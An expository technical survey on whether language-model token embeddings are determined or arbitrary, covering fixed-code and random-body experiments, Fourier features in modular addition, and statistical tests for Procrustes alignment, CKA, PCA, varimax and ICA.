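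Bochkov trained three models of each design, each with about 500 million parameters and a different random seed. The average perplexity was 2.36 with binary codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. A version that scrambled the codes with one fixed, reversible rule scored 2.39 after slightly less training. Perplexity differed by 4.5 to 4.8 per cent between seeds of the same design, more than the gap between designs, and Bochkov does not claim either design is better.

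The codes had some structure. The tokenizer partly follows Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so related characters can share bits, and the scrambling rule preserves some relationships between codes. Bochkov lists several missing controls, including fixed random vectors, a learned table with only 16 numbers per token and more than one scrambling rule. Without them, we can't tell which property of the codes matters.

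In a larger experiment, however, fixed codes did worse than learned embeddings. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One had learned embeddings and four had versions of the fixed 16-bit codes. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the model with learned embeddings scored 47.7 per cent and the others scored between 42.3 and 44.5. On HellaSwag, which tests the choice of sensible endings, it scored 57.8 per cent and the others scored between 51.4 and 53.3. One of the fixed-code models had an extra layer to make up for most of the missing parameters, but it still scored lower than the learned-embedding model on both tests.

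Bochkov trained only one model per design, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The simplest reading is that learned embeddings are useful but not necessary. Scaling every code to the same length raised the LAMBADA score by 1.8 points over the plain codes.

Fixing the input vectors leaves most of the coordinate system free. The binary codes span only 16 of the larger model's 2,048 dimensions. Once the gains are folded into the weights, any rotation of the other 2,032 dimensions leaves the codes unchanged, and the body's weights can be adjusted to compensate. That leaves 2,063,496 of the original 2,096,128 rotation angles free, so two models with the same codes can have very different internal coordinates. Fixed embeddings that spanned every dimension would remove this freedom.

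### Training only the embeddings around a random body

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random starting weights of a transformer's body and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, these models learned four tasks perfectly:

- addition modulo 199
- addition of ten-digit numbers
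- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence
- checking whether brackets balance

These are median results over ten random starts.

Modular addition required training both the embedding and the unembedding. Training only the embedding gave 1.2 per cent accuracy on new sums, and training only the unembedding gave 0.4 per cent, which is about chance.

The trained embeddings arranged the 199 numbers in circles, as they do in fully trained models. A circle in the embedding matrix therefore does not show that the layers after it have learned anything. Zhong and Andreas attribute the result to subspace selection, in which training finds the few directions along which the random body already computes something useful. The ten strongest directions accounted for 73 per cent of the variance of these embeddings, compared with 42 per cent in a fully trained model.

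A random body needs many dimensions for this to work. With 16-dimensional vectors, its accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3 per cent, while a fully trained model of the same width reached 97.2 per cent.

Random bodies also did poorly when the model had to store a lot of information. In a test of memorising arbitrary associations, the random-body model recalled 4.5 per cent of them and the fully trained model recalled 80.5 per cent. On TinyStories, a random body with vectors of 512 numbers reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model with vectors of 32 numbers. Full training brought the loss down to 1.35. The random-body model wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but its stories wandered and repeated themselves.

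### Where the meaning of words sits

Bochkov's models show that a transformer can use language even when its input vectors store nothing about what words mean. Zhong and Andreas show that a transformer can do a good deal with trained embeddings and an untrained body, though it falls far short of good language modelling. Where a model stores its knowledge evidently depends partly on which parts are trained.

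Bochkov's 2025 paper goes further and concludes that meaning is not a property of the embedding matrix. The experiments don't support this for ordinary models, which may use their learned embeddings even though a model can work without them. The Dutch and Italian results suggest that they do, since GPT-2's body worked best with embeddings that matched words' meanings closely enough to pick out translations.

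Grammar seems to be divided between the embeddings and the frozen body. GPT-2's Dutch sentences sometimes had English word order, which must have come from the frozen body. But the Italian model correctly put adjectives after nouns, even though only its embeddings were trained on Italian.

The role of the unembedding is still unclear. Bochkov's binary-code models train one output vector for every token, and these vectors could group words by meaning even though the input vectors can't. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so de Vries and Nissim's experiment can't separate the two roles. None of these studies shows what the embeddings, the body and the unembedding each learn in ordinary training.

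### Waves in addition modulo 113

Arithmetic gives a clearer test, because we can work out exactly which features of an embedding the task determines. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums start again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model had a separate token for each number from 0 to 112 and learned from 30 per cent of the possible pairs.

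The researchers examined how the embedding varied as the number went from 0 to 112. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and a wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the range. Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same waves, so there are 56 frequencies to consider. A random embedding would have about 1.8 per cent of its variation at each one. The trained embedding had substantial variation at only six frequencies, and the rest of the model used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

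The model turns each number into angles, one for each frequency, and adds numbers by adding angles. For each possible answer c, it computes roughly

logit of c = sum over k of α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the α's are positive weights. Every cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. With frequency 1 alone and a weight of 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. With the five frequencies above and equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores −1.97.

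The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing all frequencies other than those five reduced it by 70 per cent. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the result for the same modulus.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. They could compare the runs without fitting a rotation, because the strength of a frequency is the length of a weighted sum of token vectors, and rotating the vectors doesn't change that length.

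| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five runs used waves, but no two used the same set of frequencies. Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each appear in two runs. If each run's frequencies were random, we would expect about 2.8 such overlaps, since two runs with m and n frequencies share mn/56 on average.

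### Relabelling the numbers

Algebra shows why no frequency is special. Suppose we rename every number by doubling it modulo 113. The sum 100 + 50 = 37 becomes 87 + 100 = 74, which is also correct. Doubling preserves every sum because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and it never gives two numbers the same name.

We can apply this to a trained model without changing its body. We give each number a the embedding that used to belong to 2a, and each answer c the unembedding that used to belong to 2c. When we ask the new model for a + b, the body receives the old embeddings of 2a and 2b, and the old unembedding of 2(a + b) gets the highest logit. That unembedding now belongs to a + b, so the answer is correct.

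A wave of frequency k in the old numbering has frequency 2k in the new one, so the new embeddings contain different waves. Doubling the main run's frequencies, and subtracting any result above 56 from 113, gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. Other multipliers work just as well. Since 113 is prime, some multiplier turns any given frequency into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another.

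Training doesn't favour one either, as long as the starting weights and the choice of training pairs treat all numbers alike. A similar argument explains the random orientation of independent runs. Here the argument holds even with Adam, because relabelling only reorders the rows of the embedding matrix.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the random seed determines which frequency each neuron learns in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron's starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal numbers of neurons for each frequency in a wide network of a similar kind, as we would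 expect if the task does not favour any frequency.

The concentration on waves is therefore a finding about how these models solve the task, but the particular frequencies depend on the random seed. The number of frequencies a model uses depends on the design. The network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 had 512 neurons and used all 11 possible frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that one-layer MLPs use every frequency and one-layer transformers use far fewer. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule made a network spread its reliance over more frequencies.

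The embeddings do not always concentrate on a few waves. They did not when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, although the waves still explained most of the variation in the logits.

Relabelling by multiplication changes every frequency by the same factor, so their ratios modulo 113 stay the same. If the same ratios appeared across many seeds, that could be a real finding. The argument is also weaker when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 66, frequency 33 only separates odd numbers from even ones, and no relabelling by multiplication turns it into frequency 1.

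In a model with untied embeddings, such as the one Nanda and colleagues trained, we can also relabel the numbers by shifting each one by a constant s, if we shift the answers by 2s. Combining the 112 multipliers with the 113 shifts gives 12,656 assignments of vectors to numbers that work equally well with the same frozen body, measured over all possible sums. Relearning the embeddings could return any of them. The circles would lie in the same planes as before, but individual numbers would be in different places, so a token-by-token comparison could lead us to conclude wrongly that the model had learned something else.

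Ordinary language has no such exact symmetry. Only tokens with almost identical uses, such as two rare first names, are nearly interchangeable. Swapping "the" and "cat" throughout a text changes which words follow which, so the text helps to identify each token. This helps explain why relearned Dutch and Italian words ended up next to their translations.

### Expected results for each design

The table assumes that the two designs with a frozen body use several independent random starts and enough training for the runs to predict about equally well. In the third row, embeddings count as determined if the model predicts well only with particular vectors.

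| Design | Expected result if the embeddings are determined | Expected result if they are arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained body frozen, embeddings relearned | Vectors match the original and each other without a rotation, except in directions that barely affect the loss | Runs predict equally well with different vectors, or with the same vectors assigned to different tokens |
| Everything retrained from new seeds | Quantities that survive rotation, such as dot products between tokens, agree across seeds | These quantities vary from seed to seed, as the frequencies do in modular addition |
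| Arbitrary embeddings frozen, body trained | Models predict clearly worse than with learned embeddings, however long they train | Any vectors that tell the tokens apart give about the same final loss |
| Random body frozen, embeddings and unembedding trained | Runs around the same body match without a rotation, and runs around different bodies share quantities that survive rotation | Runs predict equally well with different vectors, even around the same body |

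## Fitting a rotation between two models and testing the fit

To compare two separately trained models token by token, a researcher first has to find a rotation that aligns their embeddings. A short calculation gives the best one. But even unrelated vectors have a best-fitting rotation, and with hundreds of coordinates the fit can look good. Most of the work is therefore showing that the fit is better than chance.

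### The Procrustes solution

Suppose token i has the vector x_i in one model and y_i in the other, for n tokens and d coordinates. The Procrustes fit is the rotation R that minimises the sum of the squared distances between Rx_i and y_i. It takes four steps:

1. Centre both sets by subtracting each model's average vector.
2. Form the cross-product matrix M = Σ y_i x_iᵀ, which has d rows and d columns.
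3. Take its singular value decomposition, M = ASBᵀ. A and B are orthogonal, and S has the singular values s₁ to s_d on its diagonal, none of them negative.
4. Multiply the two outer factors to get R = ABᵀ.

This works because rotation doesn't change lengths, so minimising the distances is the same as maximising the total dot product, Σ y_i · Rx_i. That total equals Σ s_j q_jj, where the q_jj are the diagonal entries of AᵀRB. This matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The best choice makes every diagonal entry 1, which gives R = ABᵀ. The total is then the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm. Dividing it by the size of the two sets gives a normalised alignment:

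a = (s₁ + … + s_d) / √(Σ|x_i|² × Σ|y_i|²).

The measure of fit is the cosine between the two sets after rotation, with each set written out as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the rotation carries one set exactly onto the other, apart from overall scale.

For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the other. Both sets of vectors average to zero. The rows of M are (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation. The squared lengths in each set add up to 10, so the alignment is (8 + 2)/10 = 1.

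The fitted R includes a reflection when its determinant is −1. Flipping the sign of the column of A that belongs to the smallest singular value, then recomputing R, removes the reflection.

*Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* (Jasa, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) compares squared distance with other measures of error that require a slower numerical search. Even where another measure was better in principle, the closed-form solution for squared distance was often a workable substitute.

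### Choosing a class of maps

A rotation is one of several maps that could be fitted between two models, and each makes a different assumption about how they are related. A permutation assumes that every coordinate has a single counterpart with the same sign. A signed permutation also allows the counterpart to have the opposite sign. A rotation lets coordinates mix but assumes that distances between tokens agree. A general linear map also allows stretching and assumes only that one model's vectors are linear functions of the other's. A model's architecture determines which of these maps are exact symmetries, but the choice of map between two separately trained models is a hypothesis about how they are related.

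Each class contains the one before it, so a wider class always fits the tokens used for fitting at least as well. The table shows how well the best map from each class aligns two unrelated sets of 5,120 random 512-dimensional vectors. The first two values are rough estimates.

| Class of map | What the fit can choose | Alignment by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The order of the coordinates | 0.04 |
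| Signed permutation | The order and the signs | 0.04 |
| Rotation | 130,816 angles | 0.27 |
| Any linear map | 262,144 numbers | 0.32 |

By this measure, rotations overfit almost as much as unrestricted linear maps do.

A good match between single coordinates isn't enough reason to choose a permutation, because randomly rotated axes can match nearly as well. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) predicted each coordinate of one language model from the most strongly correlated coordinate of another. Over 12 pairs of models, the average score was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The original axes did better in every pair, so they do have something in common across models.

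A wider class of maps can fit better and still be less useful. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps between models that were each trained on a single language. Affine maps and small neural networks reconstructed the target vectors more accurately than a rotation, but they were worse at finding the matching sentence in the other language.

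### How well two random clouds align

The chance level for a rotation follows from the magnitude of M. Suppose all coordinates in both sets are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each entry of M is then a sum of n products with mean zero, so its typical size is √n. When n is much larger than d, M behaves like √n times a d × d matrix of independent standard normal entries.

The singular values of such a matrix, divided by √d, follow the quarter-circular law, one of the results covered in *Around the circular law* (2011). They lie between 0 and 2, with a density shaped like a quarter of an ellipse, and their average is 8/(3π), or about 0.85. The nuclear norm of M is therefore about 0.85 × d × √d × √n. Each set has a total squared length of about nd, so

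a ≈ 0.85 d√(dn) / (nd) = 0.85 √(d/n).

With 512 coordinates, the chance level is 0.27 for 5,120 tokens and 0.08 for 51,200. Halving it takes four times as many tokens. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) derives the expected result of aligning pure Gaussian noise. That result also depends on the nuclear norm, so it isn't zero.

Many papers report explained variance instead of the alignment, a. If the fit includes the best overall scale factor, the explained variance is a², so an alignment of 0.27 gives 7 per cent. Without a scale factor, and with two sets of the same total size, the explained variance is 2a − 1, which is negative for any alignment below 0.5 and −46 per cent for an alignment of 0.27. A paper therefore needs to report whether its fit included a scale factor.

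The formula fails when there are fewer tokens than coordinates. With 50 tokens and 512 coordinates, two unrelated sets of Gaussian vectors have an alignment of about 0.98. Random vectors in many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles, so any 50 of them form almost the same shape. A rotation can therefore carry one set almost exactly onto another.

The 50 centred vectors span at most 49 dimensions, which leaves the rotation undetermined in the other 463. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that a linear map fitted to so few vectors sends the part of a new vector outside their span to zero, while a rotation keeps it. But the rotation turns that part in an arbitrary direction, so keeping it doesn't make the result more accurate.

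### Concentrated variance and correlated tokens

Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others. If nearly all their variance were spread evenly over 10 of the 512 directions, the formula would apply with d = 10, and the chance level for 5,120 tokens would be 0.04 instead of 0.27.

Correlated tokens raise the chance level. If a sample of 51,200 tokens contains only 5,120 distinct pairs of vectors, each repeated ten times, the chance level is 0.27, not 0.08. Exact repeats are an extreme case, but neighbouring positions in a text have similar internal vectors, and so do vocabulary entries such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

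A single token can also dominate the fit. If one token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the other 5,119, it accounts for 66 per cent of the total squared length. If the same token is this long in both models, the best rotation reaches an alignment of at least 0.66 even if all the other tokens are unrelated. The first token of a text often has extreme values like this, so leaving it out is safer.

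Forgetting to centre the vectors causes a similar problem. If the average vector accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length in both models, rotating one average onto the other gives an alignment of at least 0.9, no matter which tokens we pair.

### Testing a fitted rotation

The simplest test is to fit the rotation on some tokens and measure the alignment on others. For unrelated models, the expected alignment on the held-out tokens is zero, so any drop in alignment between the fitted and held-out tokens shows how much the rotation overfitted. Near-copies must stay on the same side of the split, which means holding out whole documents for internal vectors and all forms of a word together for embeddings.

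A second test is to shuffle the pairs. The researcher keeps both sets of vectors, pairs each token with a random partner, fits a new rotation and records its alignment. Repeating this perhaps 200 times shows how much alignment to expect by chance with these vectors, including the effect of concentrated variance. If b of K shuffles give an alignment at least as good as the real pairing's, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1), so 200 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.005.

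Shuffling tokens freely makes the test too lenient when they are correlated, because it also destroys the correlations that raise the chance level. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that grouped samples need restricted shuffles that preserve their dependence. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of brain activity, shifts one sequence relative to the other and moves the end round to the start. This keeps each sequence in order and removes only the match between them. The same method suits internal vectors from running text. For embeddings, shuffling only among tokens of similar frequency would show whether the match goes beyond separating common tokens from rare ones.

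Shuffling can also miss a fit that depends on a single long vector. The real pairing matches the two models' long vectors with each other and most shuffles don't, so the real pairing fits better than most shuffles and passes the test. The same rotation would fail on held-out tokens of ordinary length.

Another control replaces each set with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance. These vectors keep the overall shape of the original clouds but lose their clusters and any link between tokens. The control helps check plots in which two clouds overlap after rotation, because aligning their axes in order of length can make even two clouds of noise overlap without bringing any token close to its counterpart.

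These tests show whether a method finds structure that isn't there. To check that the method can also recover a real rotation, the researcher can apply a known random rotation to a copy of one model's vectors, add noise, and see whether the fit recovers that rotation. The vectors must span every dimension, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. If the researcher adds enough noise to match the alignment between the real models, the test shows how accurately the fit would recover a true rotation at that level of alignment.

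The most demanding test is whether the other model can use the rotated vectors. De Vries and Nissim's Procrustes vectors for GPT-2 medium failed this test, although they preserved word neighbours well. Zhou and colleagues had more success with internal vectors. They fitted a rotation on parallel sentences, then took an English model's vector for a question about a capital city, rotated it and inserted it into a German model. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. The effect held for five target languages and was nearly as strong as when vectors were swapped within a single model. The rotation was fitted on a different task, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result.

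A functional test needs controls as well, because any disturbance might change the output. *Fair Fact-Checking* rotates and shifts a model's vectors for non-English claims towards those for English ones, to improve the model's judgement of facts. Its controls were a rotation fitted to scrambled pairs, a uniform random rotation, and a shift of the same length in a random direction. All three did worse than the real fit, averaged over eight models.

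### Matching coordinates and their signs

Fitting a permutation requires a different method. The usual one computes the correlation between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

Sweeney showed that matching coordinates by maximising their total correlation fails for RMSNorm models, whose coordinates can change sign as well as order. If coordinate 17 in one copy is minus coordinate 203 in the other, their correlation is −1, so the method won't pair them. More data doesn't help. When the coordinates are uncorrelated with each other, the share matched correctly approaches the share with positive signs, which is about half for random signs. Maximising the total absolute correlation fixes this, and the sign of each matched pair's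 correlation then shows whether the coordinate changed sign.

Sweeney applied known signed permutations to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-chat and tried to recover them from 30 short texts. Ordinary matching recovered 49.4 to 49.9 per cent of the pairs, while sign-aware matching recovered all of them. In TinyLlama, 22 tokens were enough to match all 2,048 coordinates. Fitting a rotation of the same size would have needed at least 2,049 tokens, because a rotation isn't restricted to a finite list of candidates.

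Missing signs can make a transferred component useless. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B at classifying film reviews from 0.525 to 0.945, then moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Using the correct permutation without the signs gave an accuracy of 0.523, no better than without the adapter, while including the signs gave 0.944.

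Separately trained models are much harder to match. Sweeney fitted several maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 70,656 internal vectors and tested them on an equal number of held-out vectors. The last column below converts the explained variance to an approximate alignment, assuming both sets of held-out vectors had the same total size.

| Map | Explained variance on held-out text | Approximate alignment |
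|---|---|---|
| None | −0.971 | 0.01 |
| Permutation | −0.742 | 0.13 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 | 0.14 |
| Rotation | 0.146 | 0.57 |
| Linear map with a penalty on large weights | 0.467 | At least 0.68 |

Predicting the average vector every time would score 0. Both permutations scored below 0, so neither works as a map of the whole space. But they scored above −1, the expected score for a permutation or rotation that captures no shared structure, since its predictions are full-sized but point in the wrong directions. The permutations therefore captured a little shared structure. The rotation captured much more, and with the best scale factor it would have explained about 33 per cent of the variance. That is still well below the linear map, which suggests that mapping one model to the other also requires stretching some directions more than others.

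The signs in such a fit need a separate control. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens to destroy the pairing, 49.7 per cent of the fitted signs were negative, so finding about half of the coordinates reversed is not evidence of real sign flips.

A few individual coordinates did match. For the smaller Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney kept only coordinates whose partner and sign were the same on encyclopedia text, maths problems and code. This left 28 of 896, ten of them with negative signs. Sweeney then raised each of those ten by eight standard deviations in one model, lowered its partner in the other and compared the effects on the logits. The average correlation was 0.185, compared with −0.010 when both coordinates were raised. The effect is modest, but the correlation was higher with the fitted sign in all ten cases.

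Models with a common ancestor may need no map. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of it trained further on mathematics, 96.2 per cent of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number. A sparse autoencoder transferred between the two without a map had a reconstruction error of 0.673, on a scale where guessing the average scores 1. A fitted rotation raised the error to 1.115. For related models, using no map is therefore a baseline that any fitted map should beat.

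### Comparing models without fitting a map

An analyst who only wants to know how similar two models are can avoid fitting a map by comparing quantities that rotations leave unchanged, such as the dot products in the Gram matrix. If K and L are the Gram matrices of two models' centred vectors, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between them:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

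Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when the two models' sets of token vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. The models can have different numbers of coordinates, because both Gram matrices have one row per token. But CKA doesn't provide a map between the models, so it can't be used to move vectors from one model into the other and test them there.

CKA has a chance level too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact average over all shuffles of n tokens:

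chance CKA = √(p_A p_B) / (n − 1).

Here p is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance. It is p = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions. Two unrelated Gaussian clouds with 512 coordinates and 5,120 tokens have a CKA of about 0.09. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 tokens, the CKA is about 0.80, which could be mistaken for strong agreement. A debiased version of CKA has a chance level of exactly zero, and its standard deviation over shuffles is 0.0014 with 1,000 tokens.

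Shuffled scores also make a raw CKA easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compared 36 pairs of single-language models on translated sentences and found an average CKA of 0.76 for correct translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones. For individual words, the values were 0.36 and 0.03. Both gaps are large, though 0.36 might have looked low without the shuffled score.

Chance levels matter most for claims about trends, because larger models usually have wider vectors and width affects the chance level. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they improve. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence using 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. They used shuffling to find the value τ that scores rarely exceed by chance, then rescaled each observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if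 s was below τ.

This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation between Procrustes distance and ability from 0.89 to 0.39. The overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two models kept a correlation of about 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 0.01 in this study, and doesn't depend on the models' width.

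Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which raises the chance level further. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the best match it produces. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure with 500 shuffles.

Shi and colleagues object that this correction can itself create a trend. The threshold comes from the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models match best. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend kept its sign. It is therefore still unsettled whether the overall geometry of these models converges. An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the layers before looking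 at the scores and using debiased CKA.

### Shared geometry within model families

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the embeddings of models that share a tokenizer but differ in size. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated these cosines between models.

Most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families had high correlations, and each Llama 3 model had a correlation near 1 with its instruction-tuned version. But among the Llama 3 models with separate embeddings and unembeddings, only the unembeddings were similar. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations, which Lee and colleagues could not explain because too little is known about their training.

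Lee and colleagues didn't need to fit a map because they compared cosines. But stretched axes could explain the low correlations between separate embeddings, so low correlations don't prove that the models store different information about tokens. The high correlations might partly reflect token frequency, if common and rare tokens occupy different regions in every model. Models in the same family also probably shared much of their training text, as Lee and colleagues assume.

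They also compared the models at a smaller scale by approximating each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. The weights were similar across models for most tokens. Some tokens had a similarity of zero, possibly because they hardly occur in the training text and their vectors are still close to their random starting values.

Lee and colleagues then used the shared geometry to transfer steering vectors between models. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. They fitted a linear map between two models' unembeddings on 100,000 tokens and applied it to the first model's steering vectors. For most of the behaviours tested, such as refusal and sycophancy, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. Vectors transferred between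 GPT-2 models usually reduced toxic output about as well as the original ones.

Transferring a steering vector is a smaller step than stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. For a steering vector, the map between models only has to work for one direction, whereas for a stitched model it has to work for everything the later layers read. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which stitched networks performed almost as well as the originals.

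The method also assumes that the linear map between the models is close to a scaled rotation. If two models give the same probabilities and a matrix A maps the final vectors of one to those of the other, then A⁻ᵀ maps the unembeddings. A steering vector is added to the internal vectors, so A should map it too, but Lee and colleagues used a map fitted to the unembeddings. For models of equal width, A and A⁻ᵀ give the same direction for every vector only when A is a rotation multiplied by a constant. The successful transfers suggest that these models are close enough to that case in the directions that matter for steering.

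## Rotating one model's vectors to find meaningful axes

A Procrustes fit rotates one model's vectors to match another's. A researcher looking for meaningful axes within a single model has no such target, so they have to choose the rotation by some other rule. They might pick directions of large variance, or axes on which only a few words have large values. They might also train the rotation until the model behaves as a known algorithm predicts. These methods return axes even for random vectors, so finding axes is not evidence that they mean anything.

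### Principal components with nearly equal variances

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the vectors vary most as its first axis. Each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have true variances of 1.02 and 1.00, so the first component lies along the first coordinate. A researcher estimates the covariance matrix from 2,500 vectors and gets one with rows (1.02, 0.02) and (0.02, 1.00). The 0.02 off the diagonal is a sampling error of ordinary size, since 1/√2,500 = 0.02. For a matrix with rows (a, c) and (c, b), the angle θ between the first component and the first coordinate satisfies

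tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b).

Here the right side is 0.04/0.02 = 2, so the component is 31.7 degrees from its true direction. An error of −0.02 would turn it as far the other way, so the components from two samples could differ by 63 degrees. If the true variances were 2 and 1, the same error would turn the component by only about 1 degree. If the true variances were equal, every direction in the plane would have the same variance, and sampling error alone would determine the axes.

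The sample also exaggerates the separation between the two components, since the variances along the estimated components are 1.032 and 0.988, a gap more than twice the true one. Reducing the typical error to 5 degrees would take about 335,000 independent vectors. The plane containing both components is much more stable, provided that the remaining variances are clearly smaller. A researcher can therefore make claims about the plane even when the axes inside it are uncertain.

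Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, compared two sets of 100-dimensional word vectors trained separately on the Russian Wikipedia. For each axis, Zobnin collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. The leading principal components of the two models shared far more of these words than the original coordinates did, and they appeared in almost the same order in both models. The later components had very similar variances, so Zobnin could not identify them with confidence.

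### Waves and loops from ordered data

PCA can produce regular patterns from data with a natural order. Suppose each month has a vector, and the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Shifting every month by one place then leaves the covariances unchanged, so the principal components are waves. Most come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and equal variances. Plotting the pair with the lowest frequency puts the months in order around a circle, but because the variances are equal, PCA doesn't determine where on the circle January falls. The circle shows that neighbouring months have similar vectors, but not that the model calculates with angles.

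A random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step, has no cycle, but its principal components still look like waves. If the walk has many steps and even more dimensions, component k is close to a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the walk. It accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61, 15 and 7 per cent for the first three components. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop.

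Such data can arise when researchers plot successive positions in a text, successive checkpoints of a training run or tokens for consecutive numbers. A simulated random walk with the same number and size of steps shows which patterns come from smoothness alone. The waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a model trained on modular addition are not an artefact of smoothness. Smoothness puts most of the variance into the slowest waves, but the lowest frequency in their main run was 14, and the model used its waves to make predictions.

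### Varimax and independent component analysis

PCA uses only variances and covariances. After whitening, the vectors have the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish one rotation from another. Choosing a rotation then requires other information about the shape of the vectors' distribution.

Varimax is a 1958 method for finding axes on which most values are small and a few are large. Psychologists use it to interpret questionnaires. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) defines the varimax criterion as the variance of the squared values along each axis, summed over the axes. For whitened vectors, maximising this criterion is the same as maximising the sum of the fourth powers of all the values.

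If four words have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the fourth powers of their coordinates add up to 4. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees makes every coordinate 0.707 or −0.707, which lowers the sum to 2. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, but varimax selects the original axes because they give the larger sum. Swapping the axes or reversing their signs leaves the sum at 4.

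Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes whose values are statistically independent, meaning that the value on one axis gives no information about the values on the others. A common version whitens the vectors, then rotates them so that the values on each axis are as far from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution as possible. It works because mixing independent quantities makes them more nearly normal. If two independent sources have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, a direction at angle θ to the first has excess kurtosis

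κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ.

If two independent sources with equal variance each have an excess kurtosis of 3, the excess kurtosis of the projected data is 3 along each source and 1.5 halfway between them, so the sources lie in the directions where it peaks. If both sources are normal, it is 0 at every angle. No other statistic can identify the sources in that case, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change.

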